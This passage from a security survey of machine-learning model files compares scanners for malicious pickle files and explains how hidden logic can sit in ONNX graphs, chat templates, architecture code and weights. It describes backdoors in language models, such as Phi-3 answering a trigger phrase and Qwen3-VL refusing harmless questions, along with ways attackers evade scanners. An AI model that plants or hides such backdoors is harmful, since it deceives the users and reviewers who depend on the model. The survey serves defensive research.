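| PyTorch checkpoints | In part | In part | In part | Yes |
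| Joblib | In part | In part | In part | In part |
| NumPy object arrays | In part | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Keras `.h5` | No | Yes | No | Not reported |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A scanner that can read a format may still be unable to tell malicious files from harmless ones. ModelScan and ModelAudit both raised warnings on malicious SavedModel files, but they raised identical warnings on harmless models that used the same operators.

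### What Hugging Face runs on uploads

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, on every file each time someone uploads a change. Cisco supplies an updated version for the hub's public files. ClamAV is a weak defence against malicious pickles. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) found that it flagged three of 79 malicious pickle files from the hub.

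Hugging Face has a separate scan for pickle files. *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub lists each file's imports beside it and highlights suspicious ones. The company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and warns that the scan "is not 100% foolproof".

The hub also displays results from three outside companies. JFrog's scanner analyses the code in a model file instead of treating all code as malicious. This should reduce false alarms, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Protect AI's Guardian looks for pickle, Keras and other exploits. VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects results from many antivirus programs, joined in October 2025.

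The malware scan marks files with an "ok" or "infected" badge. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge doesn't mean the file is clean. If any file in a repository is unsafe, visitors see a warning.

The pickle scan has three labels. Qin and colleagues collected the results for 8,859 files in popular new repositories:

| Label | Files | Share |
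|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

Manual inspection of all 21 "unsafe" files found none that was malicious. Most were YOLO models, which need a general function that attackers could also use. A user therefore can't tell from the "unsafe" label whether a file does any harm.

### ModelShield's design

Ali and Case's detector, ModelShield, which they published in November 2026, watches a model while it loads and runs. It supports 36 formats and works roughly as follows:

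1. It identifies the file's format and makes up a suitable input, such as a random image or a short text.
2. It wraps the framework's loading and inference functions, so that it can label everything that happens during each one.
3. As the model runs, small programs inside the Linux kernel record its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. The label follows any new process that the model starts.
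4. ModelShield compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, which include data theft, remote control, cryptocurrency mining and ransomware.

The labels matter because loading a harmless PyTorch model can produce thousands of system calls, most of them from the framework and its libraries. An earlier system by Casey and colleagues recorded suspicious calls without tracing where they came from, and 84% of the models it flagged were harmless.

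Most patterns require several linked steps. For example, ModelShield flags a model that opens a file of passwords only if the model then sends a similar amount of data over a network. This prevents many false alarms, but a model that only reads the file can pass.

### ModelShield on known files

Ali and Case tested ModelShield on the collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled for PickleBall, their restricted loader. They also tested the four static scanners and DynaHug, an earlier detector that learns what normal system calls look like.

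| Tool | Malicious files flagged, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |

DynaHug flagged everything because its developers had trained it on text-generation models, so models for other tasks looked abnormal. A scanner that watches a model run can therefore still raise many false alarms.

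ModelShield had no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files, for these reasons:

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The code ran but did nothing harmful | 23 |
| The test machine lacked a package the code needed | 5 |
| The code worked only on Windows | 4 |
| The code contained errors or needed a missing file | 4 |
| The file was not malicious at all | 1 |

Sixteen of the 23 files in the first row only printed a message, presumably to demonstrate that a pickle file can run code. A static scanner can reasonably flag such a file, because an attacker could replace the message with harmful code. ModelShield, however, flags only harm that actually occurs.

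The nine misses in the next two rows are more worrying because those files could have harmed someone with a different computer. When Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught the five files that needed them, raising its total to 52.

### ModelShield on new uploads

Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 models that people had uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones among 105,000 from Hugging Face, and none among 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. Hugging Face's own scanners had flagged six of the 41, and some of the files in a seventh. The static scanners did better when Ali and Case ran them directly:

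| Scanner | Flagged, of 41 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |

ModelShield detects all 41 of these files, but only because the list consists of files it found. It missed one of them at first. The language model GPT-5.5 flagged that file while reviewing 10,000 models that ModelShield had cleared, and Ali and Case then added a pattern for it.

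The 41 files are also harder to detect than a typical sample. At least 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and 11 mention ModelScan. Many uploaders were evidently trying to show that a particular scanner would miss their file. Ali and Case count only two of the 41 as real malware. The low scores therefore show how well people can evade a scanner they have studied, and may understate how well the scanners do against less careful attackers.

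A smaller test gives a fairer idea of ModelShield's recall. Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every alarm by hand. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, eight of which were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their harmful code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing else with it.

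ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can check about 4,900 models a day. Ali and Case kept it running on Hugging Face until 19 August, and it found 105 more malicious models among 224,164. It caught one within an hour of upload, when the model already had 126 downloads.

### DITTO: judging how a file uses a function

Qin and colleagues designed DITTO, an emulation-based scanner from October 2026, to cut the false alarms that lists produce. DITTO lets the framework's own loader open the file, then intercepts the pickle instructions before Python can execute them. It follows the routine instructions and records each risky import, call or change. It then discards every step unconnected to a risky one. Finally, a language model judges whether the remaining steps look like the normal rebuilding of a model.

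DITTO recorded 258 steps in one malicious file and kept the two that import and call a function that executes text as code. Removing the routine steps also makes the verdicts more accurate. When the researchers gave the language model the full record, false alarms rose from seven to 50.

To compare DITTO with other scanners, they assembled PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates here leave out any file that a scanner couldn't read:

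| Scanner | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

PickleScan's 0% is therefore too generous, because it couldn't read at least seven of the malicious files.

PickleScan's false alarms came largely from a group of 706 harmless files, of which it flagged 177 (25.1%). The group consists of 685 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and the 21 it had labelled "unsafe". These files aren't typical of the hub, so PickleScan probably raises fewer false alarms on ordinary uploads.

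DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model it uses. The results above are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. In seven of DeepSeek's 20 false alarms over three runs, the explanation described normal behaviour but the verdict was malicious. The researchers also assembled the benchmark themselves, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence. DITTO takes 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about a quarter of a second or less for the other scanners.

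### SafePickle: counting instructions

Ohayon and colleagues take a statistical approach. Their scanner, SafePickle, ignores which functions a file names and looks only at how often each kind of pickle instruction occurs:

share of instruction i = number of times i occurs / number of instructions in the file

For example, four of the 15 instructions in the small harmless file traced earlier are BINPUT, so BINPUT's share is 27%. Ohayon and colleagues calculated these shares for 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, and trained several standard classifiers to separate the two groups. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, did best on these files. It caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test and flagged 3.1% of the harmless ones.

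The paper compares tools by their F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. It reports 90.01% for the random forest and 62.75% for the best existing scanner, but the two numbers don't seem to measure the same thing. The forest's error rates fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, and they produce 90.01% only if you average the F1 scores for malicious and harmless files. PickleScan's published score matches the F1 for malicious files alone. Measured that way, the forest scores about 82%, still the highest in the comparison.

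SafePickle did worse on files from another source. On the PickleBall collection, the forest trained on the researchers' own files caught 93% of the malicious files but flagged 39% of the harmless ones. PickleScan caught 97% and flagged 7%, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that SafePickle consistently outperforms existing scanners.

SafePickle classifies a file in about a millisecond, and it caught all nine of the disguised files that the researchers recreated from an earlier study. They haven't yet tested it against attackers who know how it works.

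### Why Fickling's scores vary so much

The published results for Fickling are so different that they could describe several tools:

| Study | Test files | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Its own | 100% | 1% |
| Digregorio and colleagues | PickleBall's | 100% | 37.8% |
| Ohayon and colleagues | PickleBall's | 88.2% | 42.9% |
| Ali and Case | PickleBall's | 2.4% | 100% |
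| Qin and colleagues | PickleBench | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Ohayon and colleagues | Their own | 57.1% | 14.3% |

Fickling can analyse a pickle file by itself or check each import while a framework loads the file. In the second mode, the framework opens the archive, so Fickling doesn't need to parse it. The machine-learning allowlist that Trail of Bits tested is part of this second mode. Qin and colleagues instead describe a default list that permits only a few basic Python types, which would explain why almost every real model failed.

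Studies also differ in how they treat unreadable files. Ali and Case report that Fickling couldn't read PyTorch archives, yet in their results it flagged every harmless file and almost no malicious ones. They most likely counted an unreadable file as a mistake whether it was harmless or malicious. In their test on 10,000 uploads, the four static scanners together flagged only 565 models, so Fickling can't have flagged everything there.

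A scanner's false positive rate also depends on what counts as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues relabeled 21 supposedly malicious files, such as those that only print a message, as harmless. This raised Fickling's false positive rate from 37.8% to 42.5%, although its output hadn't changed.

Trail of Bits' own figures come from a favourable test. The company built its allowlist from popular Hugging Face files and also took its harmless test files from public Hugging Face repositories. It made the malicious test files by inserting harmful code into the harmless ones. The result shows that the allowlist works on common kinds of model, but the other studies included more files from libraries it may not cover.

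### Why most alarms are false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are very rare. The share of alarms that are real is

r × m / (r × m + f × h)

where r is the recall, f is the false positive rate, and m and h are the numbers of malicious and harmless files.

Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 Hugging Face uploads, so m is 41 and h is 104,959. On the PickleBall files, PickleScan's recall was 79/84, or 94%, and its false positive rate was 16/252, or 6.3%. The second row of the table uses its 56% recall on the 41 new files instead:

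| Recall | Malicious models flagged | Malicious models missed | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 39 | 2 | about 6,660 | 1 in 170 |
| 56% | 23 | 18 | about 6,660 | 1 in 290 |

The calculation assumes that each upload is a single file, that PickleScan's error rates on the PickleBall files apply to the whole hub, and that the 41 malicious models were the only ones. None of these assumptions is quite true. Many uploads contain no pickle file, so they can't trigger a pickle scanner. There were also probably more than 41 malicious models, because ModelShield missed three of the eight in the smaller test. If the true rate is eight in 10,000, the 105,000 uploads included about 84 malicious models, and PickleScan would flag about 79 of them. About 1 in 85 alarms would then be real.

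As a direct check, 8 of the 565 alarms in the smaller test were real, or about 1 in 70. In all these estimates, more than 98% of alarms are false. A hub that removed every flagged model would therefore remove mostly harmless ones, and users who keep seeing false warnings may learn to ignore them.

A lower false positive rate would help far more than higher recall. With DITTO's benchmark results, the same uploads would produce about 735 false alarms and 41 correct ones, so about 1 alarm in 19 would be real. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 files, which is encouraging, but that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of about 1%. That rate would produce over a thousand false alarms on these uploads.

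Recall can also fall once attackers study a scanner. Ali and Case tried 29 published ways of disguising an attack. No static scanner detected all of them, but ModelShield did.

### Running models in isolation

Digregorio and colleagues' 2026 study provides the strongest evidence that observing a model's behaviour can avoid false alarms. Their detector, RE-MOAT, flags any effect on the host that isn't on an allowlist, whereas ModelShield looks for behaviour known to be harmful. The researchers built their allowlist by running 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face.

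They then loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from the hub. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all were malicious. The researchers didn't inspect the files that passed, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. They left out about 12% of the files they had collected because the test environment lacked the software those files needed. They also tested only what happens when a file is loaded.

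Static scanning and observing a file as it runs can each catch some attacks that the other misses. A static scanner can find code that would run only on Windows or after a long delay, while observation can catch an attack that uses functions missing from the scanner's list. A hub could reject known attacks with a fast static scan and run the remaining doubtful files in isolation. Ali and Case recommend using both methods.

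Isolation is also useful without a detector, especially in a virtual machine with no network connection or stored passwords. A container gives weaker protection, since one variant of the cryptominer in the fake Qwen2 models could escape from containers. The machine has to stay isolated for as long as the model is in use, because some attacks act only at inference time.

### Logic that scanners can't judge

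ModelShield and RE-MOAT look for harm to the host, so both could miss a chat template or graph that changes only the model's answers. DITTO and SafePickle examine only pickle instructions, so they wouldn't read the template or graph.

A scanner could report the conditions it finds in templates and graphs for someone to review, but it can't determine whether a condition is unwanted. That depends on what the model's publisher has told the user and what the user wants the model to do, and this information isn't in the file.

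## Which formats let a file carry hidden logic?

All six formats can carry hidden logic. Pickle files, TorchScript archives and compiled engines can contain hidden code, and ONNX graphs and GGUF templates can contain hidden rules. Safetensors files can contain neither, but their weights, like those in any format, can belong to a model that someone trained to misbehave under a secret condition.

### Where the logic can sit

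**Host code** is the most powerful place. Besides attacking the machine, it can watch the model's inputs and replace its answers.

**An explicit rule** in a graph or template tests for a condition and changes the numbers or the text when that condition is met. A reviewer who looks in the right place can read the rule.

**Weights** can also encode a condition without an explicit rule in the file. For example, a network unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where each input is 0 or 1, outputs 0.5 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A large model contains millions of units with less tidy numbers, and training can combine them to produce a response to one particular phrase or image.

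Further training changes the weights but normally leaves code, graphs and templates unchanged. A sandbox limits what host code can reach, but it doesn't stop a hidden rule or a trained-in trigger, because these need only the model's own inputs and outputs.

### A stored program is not hidden logic

A file can also hold a dormant program, like the Windows trojans that an attacker appended to two GGUF models in November 2026. Such a program doesn't affect the model's behaviour and runs only if something outside the model starts it.

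In the best-known early demonstration, *EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021) replaced some of an image classifier's weights with pieces of malware. The 178-megabyte model held 36.9 megabytes of malware and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The antivirus engines on VirusTotal did not detect the malware.

The attack needs a second program already running on the victim's computer. This program, which Wang and colleagues call the receiver, extracts the pieces, reassembles the malware and starts it. An attacker who has a receiver in place can already run code on the machine, so the model only provides a discreet way to deliver more code.

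Safetensors doesn't stop someone from hiding data in a model's weights, because its loader accepts any bytes of the right length as weights. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports that the least significant bits of the weights could hold a lot of hidden data in every model tested. Models often store their weights more precisely than they need to, so quantized models should have less spare room. Rounding the weights would probably destroy anything hidden in those bits.

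### Rules in a computation graph

*ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, HiddenLayer, October 2024) showed that an attacker can add a rule to a trained model by editing its graph, without retraining it. Its examples were three edited ONNX models. An image classifier gave a wrong label when a picture contained a chosen mark. An object detector stopped reporting a person if a cup was also in view. Phi-3, a small language model, replied to a trigger phrase with a fixed sentence.

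Wickens and colleagues say the technique needs a format that stores a graph, such as ONNX or TensorFlow's, though they call it format-agnostic. Safetensors and today's GGUF files don't store a graph.

HiddenLayer published measurements the following year in *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025). Ring and Divyanshu used a small network that decides whether a picture contains a person. They made one version respond to a mark in the picture by adding a rule to the graph, and another respond to the same mark by training it on mislabelled pictures. They then trained both further on clean pictures, as a company might before using a downloaded model.

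| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Rule in the graph | 76.77% | 100% |
| Rule in the graph, after further training | 77.43% | 100% |
| Trained-in trigger | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Trained-in trigger, after further training | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The untouched model's 36% presumably comes from ordinary mistakes that happen to match what the attacker wants. Ring and Divyanshu write that further training more than halved the trained-in trigger's effect. If the untouched model is the baseline, further training removed the effect entirely.

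This is a single test on one small network with two possible answers, and HiddenLayer sells a scanner that detects such rules. The comparison also favors the graph rule, because the trained-in trigger was weak from the start and lowered accuracy by nine points. A more skilful attacker might have trained a sturdier one. But the result for the graph rule needs little statistical support, because further training adjusts the weights, and the rule consisted of fixed operations and constants that training didn't change.

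The rule also kept working after the researchers converted the model from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT. In the ONNX version, the rule appears as branches added to what was a single path.

A graph that can't open files or use the network may still expose private data. Services often process several users' requests in one batch. In their survey, Childress and colleagues describe an attack in which a model's structure lets one user read or change the results of another user in the same batch. ONNX's limits on operators don't prevent this, because the attack moves data only within the model's calculation.

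There is little evidence that anyone has used graph rules against real users. Protect AI's scanner labelled a public ONNX file, SoccerTwos, as containing an architectural backdoor, but Childress and colleagues know of no public analysis showing that a trigger works in it or in any other flagged model. The figure of 51,700 models in their introduction covers unsafe or suspicious findings of every kind, although the wording can suggest that the scanner found suspicious graph structures in all of them.

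### Rules in the architecture's code

Since 2022, academic researchers had studied a related attack in which the attacker supplies only the code that defines a network. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues added a path from the input image to a late layer of an ordinary image classifier. The path contributes almost nothing unless the image contains a trigger, in which case the path overwhelms the rest of the network.

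On a standard test with ten kinds of object, the altered network was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a normal one. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing.

The researchers then discarded all the weights and retrained the network on photographs of celebrities. This removed two backdoors that other methods had placed in the weights, but the architectural one survived and again reduced accuracy to chance. A person who copies a model's code and trains it on trustworthy data can therefore still end up with a backdoor.

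This first version let the attacker cause errors but not choose which wrong answer the model gave. It also needed a direct connection from input to output with no trainable parameters, because training could otherwise cancel its effect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with such a connection and looking for components whose output hardly ever changes.

Later attacks were more precise. The survey by Childress and colleagues cites a study by Langford and colleagues in which an architectural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time after the model was completely retrained, compared with under 2% for a backdoor in the weights. Only 37% of the professional reviewers in that study noticed what had been added to the architecture.

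*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that handle both text and images. The paper's code adds a fixed adjustment to the model's intermediate values when a chosen word or character appears. In one experiment, this made Qwen3-VL refuse every harmless question that contained the trigger. In another, it made both tested models call every harmful image harmless. Accuracy without the trigger didn't change.

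The researchers also tested whether people could find the addition. They gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and an altered version of the code for two models, and 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred. Eight preferred the altered code for one model and ten for the other, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned the participants that there might be a backdoor, described how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes, but only one person found it, in one of the two models.

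The participants had just five minutes for the audit, and most were doctoral students. But they had only four files to read, while someone checking a real repository would first have to find the right file. The study is good evidence that a quick read isn't enough, but weaker evidence of what a security specialist could find in a day.

Monitoring the model's intermediate values worked better. Briglia and colleagues trained a detector on normal use and tested it on two tasks. In one, it caught 92.4% of triggered requests and raised false alarms on 9.9% of ordinary ones. In the other, it caught all 500 triggered requests and raised false alarms on 2.6% of ordinary ones. For Qwen3-VL, it also identified the word responsible in 499 of 500 cases. A service that raised an alarm on one ordinary request in ten would be hard to run, and this method can find a backdoor only once someone uses the trigger.

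### Behaviour in the weights

The strongest theoretical results concern backdoors that an examiner can't find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can make tiny changes to an application so that the model approves it. The researchers prove two main results under different assumptions about what the bank can examine.

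If a bank can only submit inputs to a model and see its answers, the company that supplies the model can hide a backdoor in it, whatever kind of model it is. The company adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the key's owner can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, so more testing won't reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that one-way functions (functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse) exist.

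That result is less worrying for a downloaded file, because its owner can inspect the whole model and might notice the added component. The other main result covers an examiner who has all the weights and the training data, and it applies to two types of simple network with a single hidden layer. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other makes a similar assumption about finding a hidden pattern in random data. The company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. A proof that the company used the right method and data wouldn't protect the bank unless the proof also covered the source of the randomness.

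Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. When the examiner has the file, their proof covers only simple networks. Modern language models have many layers, and their developers train every layer.

They also show that further training may not remove a backdoor. Any network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes it. So although the trained-in trigger disappeared in HiddenLayer's test, a trigger designed to last might not. Comparing the model with its published architecture might reveal the extra layer.

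Later work strengthened the theory. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input and that training leaves alone.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values in an image.

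In these networks, the trainer can choose a secret z such that adding it to any input x barely changes the output, even though x and x + z are quite different. A system that recognises things by comparing outputs would then confuse the two. The researchers measure the power of the secret as

strength = smallest output gap an outsider can find / largest output gap with the secret

A strength above 1 means the secret key gives its owner an ability that outsiders lack. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the strength grows exponentially with n/m, where the first layer compresses n numbers into m. They also note that one of the 2022 constructions has a strength below 1, so an outsider could produce misleading inputs at least as well as the key's owner.

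Their backdoor is also harder to detect. The 2022 proofs apply only to examiners with limited computing power, but this proof limits how well any examiner can do. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the chance of correctly flagging a backdoored model can exceed the chance of wrongly flagging a clean one by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a layer that compresses a million numbers to 100, that is about one percentage point.

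Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition, because training also adjusts their first layer. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 result covers some language models, but it relies on a cryptographic technique that is far too slow for practical use. It also requires even models with no hidden logic to contain scrambled circuits, which would look odd in a normal model.

Backdoors that attackers create by ordinary training seem much easier to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method for reading the trigger from the weights. The researchers fixed every detail of the method before applying it to new triggers and two kinds of model they hadn't used before. It identified the exact trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors. It did slightly worse when they tried to disguise the backdoor. In one small model family, it missed the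 same two models under each disguise, ranking a neighbouring word above the real trigger.

The experiments show that common methods of adding a backdoor leave traces, which is consistent with the proofs that a sufficiently careful trainer can hide one in certain networks. Fourteen models is a small sample, and attackers will adapt. For now, though, users have more reason to worry that nobody has checked the weights than that checking them wouldn't help.

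Users can also weaken some backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages a model's answers to several copies of an input, each with random noise added. The defence works if the backdoor depends on small changes to the input and the user knows roughly how small. An attacker who expects the defence can use larger changes.

No file format can rule out hidden behaviour in the weights. A loader can check the size, shape and position of every tensor, but the behaviour depends on how billions of valid numbers combine.

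### The six formats compared

This table describes each format when its loader works as the developers intended. The pickle row is for unrestricted loading. The last column covers everything except the weights, which are hard to interpret in any format.

| Format | Host code at load time | Host code at inference time | Access to files or network | Branching logic | Room for unread bytes | Ease of inspection |
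|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the code it calls | Yes | Moderate |
| Safetensors | No | No | No | No | Only as header text or unused tensors | Easy |
| ONNX | No | Only through custom operators | Reads weight files; more through custom operators | Yes | Yes | Fairly easy |
| GGUF | No | Only if the template has no sandbox | Only if the template has no sandbox | Yes, in the template | Yes | Easy |
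| TorchScript | Yes, through PyTorch's operations | Yes, through PyTorch's operations | Files | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| Compiled engines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes in `.pt2`; unclear in TensorRT | Hard |

Several of these entries are debatable.

**Pickle.** The answer in the inference column is yes because a function called during loading can alter objects that the program uses later. PyTorch's restricted loader is meant to change the first three answers to no. The pickle machine stops at the STOP instruction and never reads anything after it. Inspection is only moderately easy. A tool can list the calls without running them, but someone still has to judge whether each call is harmless.

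In a safetensors file, every byte after the header must belong to a tensor, but the loader doesn't check whether the model uses that tensor. An attacker could store data in a tensor that the model ignores. Comparing the tensor names with those the architecture expects would expose the unused tensor.

**ONNX**'s entry in the access column isn't a plain "no" because the loader opens separate weight files, and flaws in ONNX's own library could have exposed private files when it did so.

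**TorchScript** has a "yes" in the first two columns because the file access that Zhou and Song demonstrated is enough to take over a machine. One could argue for "no", since PyTorch's own interpreter runs the program.

An ordinary TensorRT engine contains no library for the host, unlike a compiled `.pt2` package. The table still marks TensorRT engines "yes" because NVIDIA warns about untrusted ones.

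### Does safetensors only move the logic elsewhere?

Digregorio and colleagues argued in 2025 that weights-only formats "merely shift the trust problem". The user still needs code that defines the architecture, and running that code is risky if it comes from a stranger.

The attack by Briglia and colleagues relies on code that comes with the model, so a user could load the model's weights from a valid safetensors file and still be exposed. The researchers point out that well-known models from Microsoft and Salesforce also require `trust_remote_code`, so users can learn little about whether a model is trustworthy from a request to switch it on.

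Few Hugging Face repositories contain custom code. If a safetensors model uses an architecture that the Transformers library already includes, the user runs the library's code, and the uploader supplies only weights and settings. Thousands of other people run the same code, so one review can benefit all of them. Each new pickle file, by contrast, can contain code that nobody else has seen.

Briglia and colleagues' attack also fails under those conditions. It stores its adjustment as an extra tensor among the weights, but the code that checks for the trigger is in the altered Python file. If the user loaded the same weights with the library's original code, nothing would use the extra tensor.

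Users can check the architecture code but may not, and the study of 14 practitioners suggests that many who did would miss a backdoor. Comparing the code with the library's official version is more reliable than reading it, because any added line shows up as a difference. Users also have to compare the chat template, which can contain hidden logic too.

### Comparison with a reference

Comparing two files to find hidden logic works best when the files should be identical. Chat templates are the easiest to compare because they are plain text. For an ONNX model, a user can export a graph from the original model and check the file against it for added nodes. Different versions of the export software may arrange the same calculation differently, so a reviewer has to decide which differences matter. A branch that connects the input directly to the final answer deserves the closest look.

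Comparing weights is less informative because legitimately adapting a model to a new task may change most of them, and a list of the changes doesn't show their purpose. Methods that look for triggers in the weights may eventually help.

The reference also has to be trustworthy, because if the original developer planted the rule, both files will contain it. A compromised compiler can also add a backdoor. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, a research attack that inserts one while the compiler translates a clean model. A reviewer could compare the source code and the weights, find no difference, and still run a backdoored engine.

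### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short value calculated from all the bytes in a file. With a modern method, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same checksum. A user who has examined a model can record its checksum and later confirm that the file hasn't changed. This check would have exposed the later replacement of the two Mir2k templates. A checksum shown next to the download is much weaker protection against a hijacked account, because whoever replaces the file can replace the checksum too.

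A digital signature ties a file's checksum to a key that only the signer should have. OpenSSF Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, signs a list of checksums for all of a model's files, whatever their format. Covering every file is important because the hidden logic may be in a Python file or a template while the weights are unchanged.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these files. If an attacker took over a well-known developer's hub account but not the signing key, users who checked signatures would notice. But a signature doesn't show that the model is harmless. The Mir2k account could have validly signed its own malicious files. A developer may also sign a model without knowing that its training data or architecture contained a backdoor.

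Signatures also stop matching when someone converts a model, which is a serious gap for GGUF. A volunteer who quantizes a model produces a new file that the original developer's signature doesn't cover. The volunteer can sign it, but users then have to trust the volunteer as well.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could work like a signature. A trainer who reveals the secret z can prove they trained the model, and anyone can check the claim by running the model on two inputs. This needs no separate signature file, but it works only for their class of networks. Revealing z also lets everyone else use the backdoor, though a more elaborate version could prove knowledge of the secret without revealing it.

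Few developers appear to check where a model came from. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for code that refers to any of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged in Protect AI's database. They found references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. They also identified recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that use flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of the model's origin.

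The 5,040 projects don't necessarily run malicious models, because scanners flag many harmless files and the most frequently mentioned model is one that Hugging Face uses for automatic tests. Nguyen and colleagues looked only at code connected to the model's name, so they could have missed checks that a company performs before the file reaches its programs. Still, a signature protects only people whose software verifies it, and verification was too rare in the code the researchers studied to show up as a pattern.
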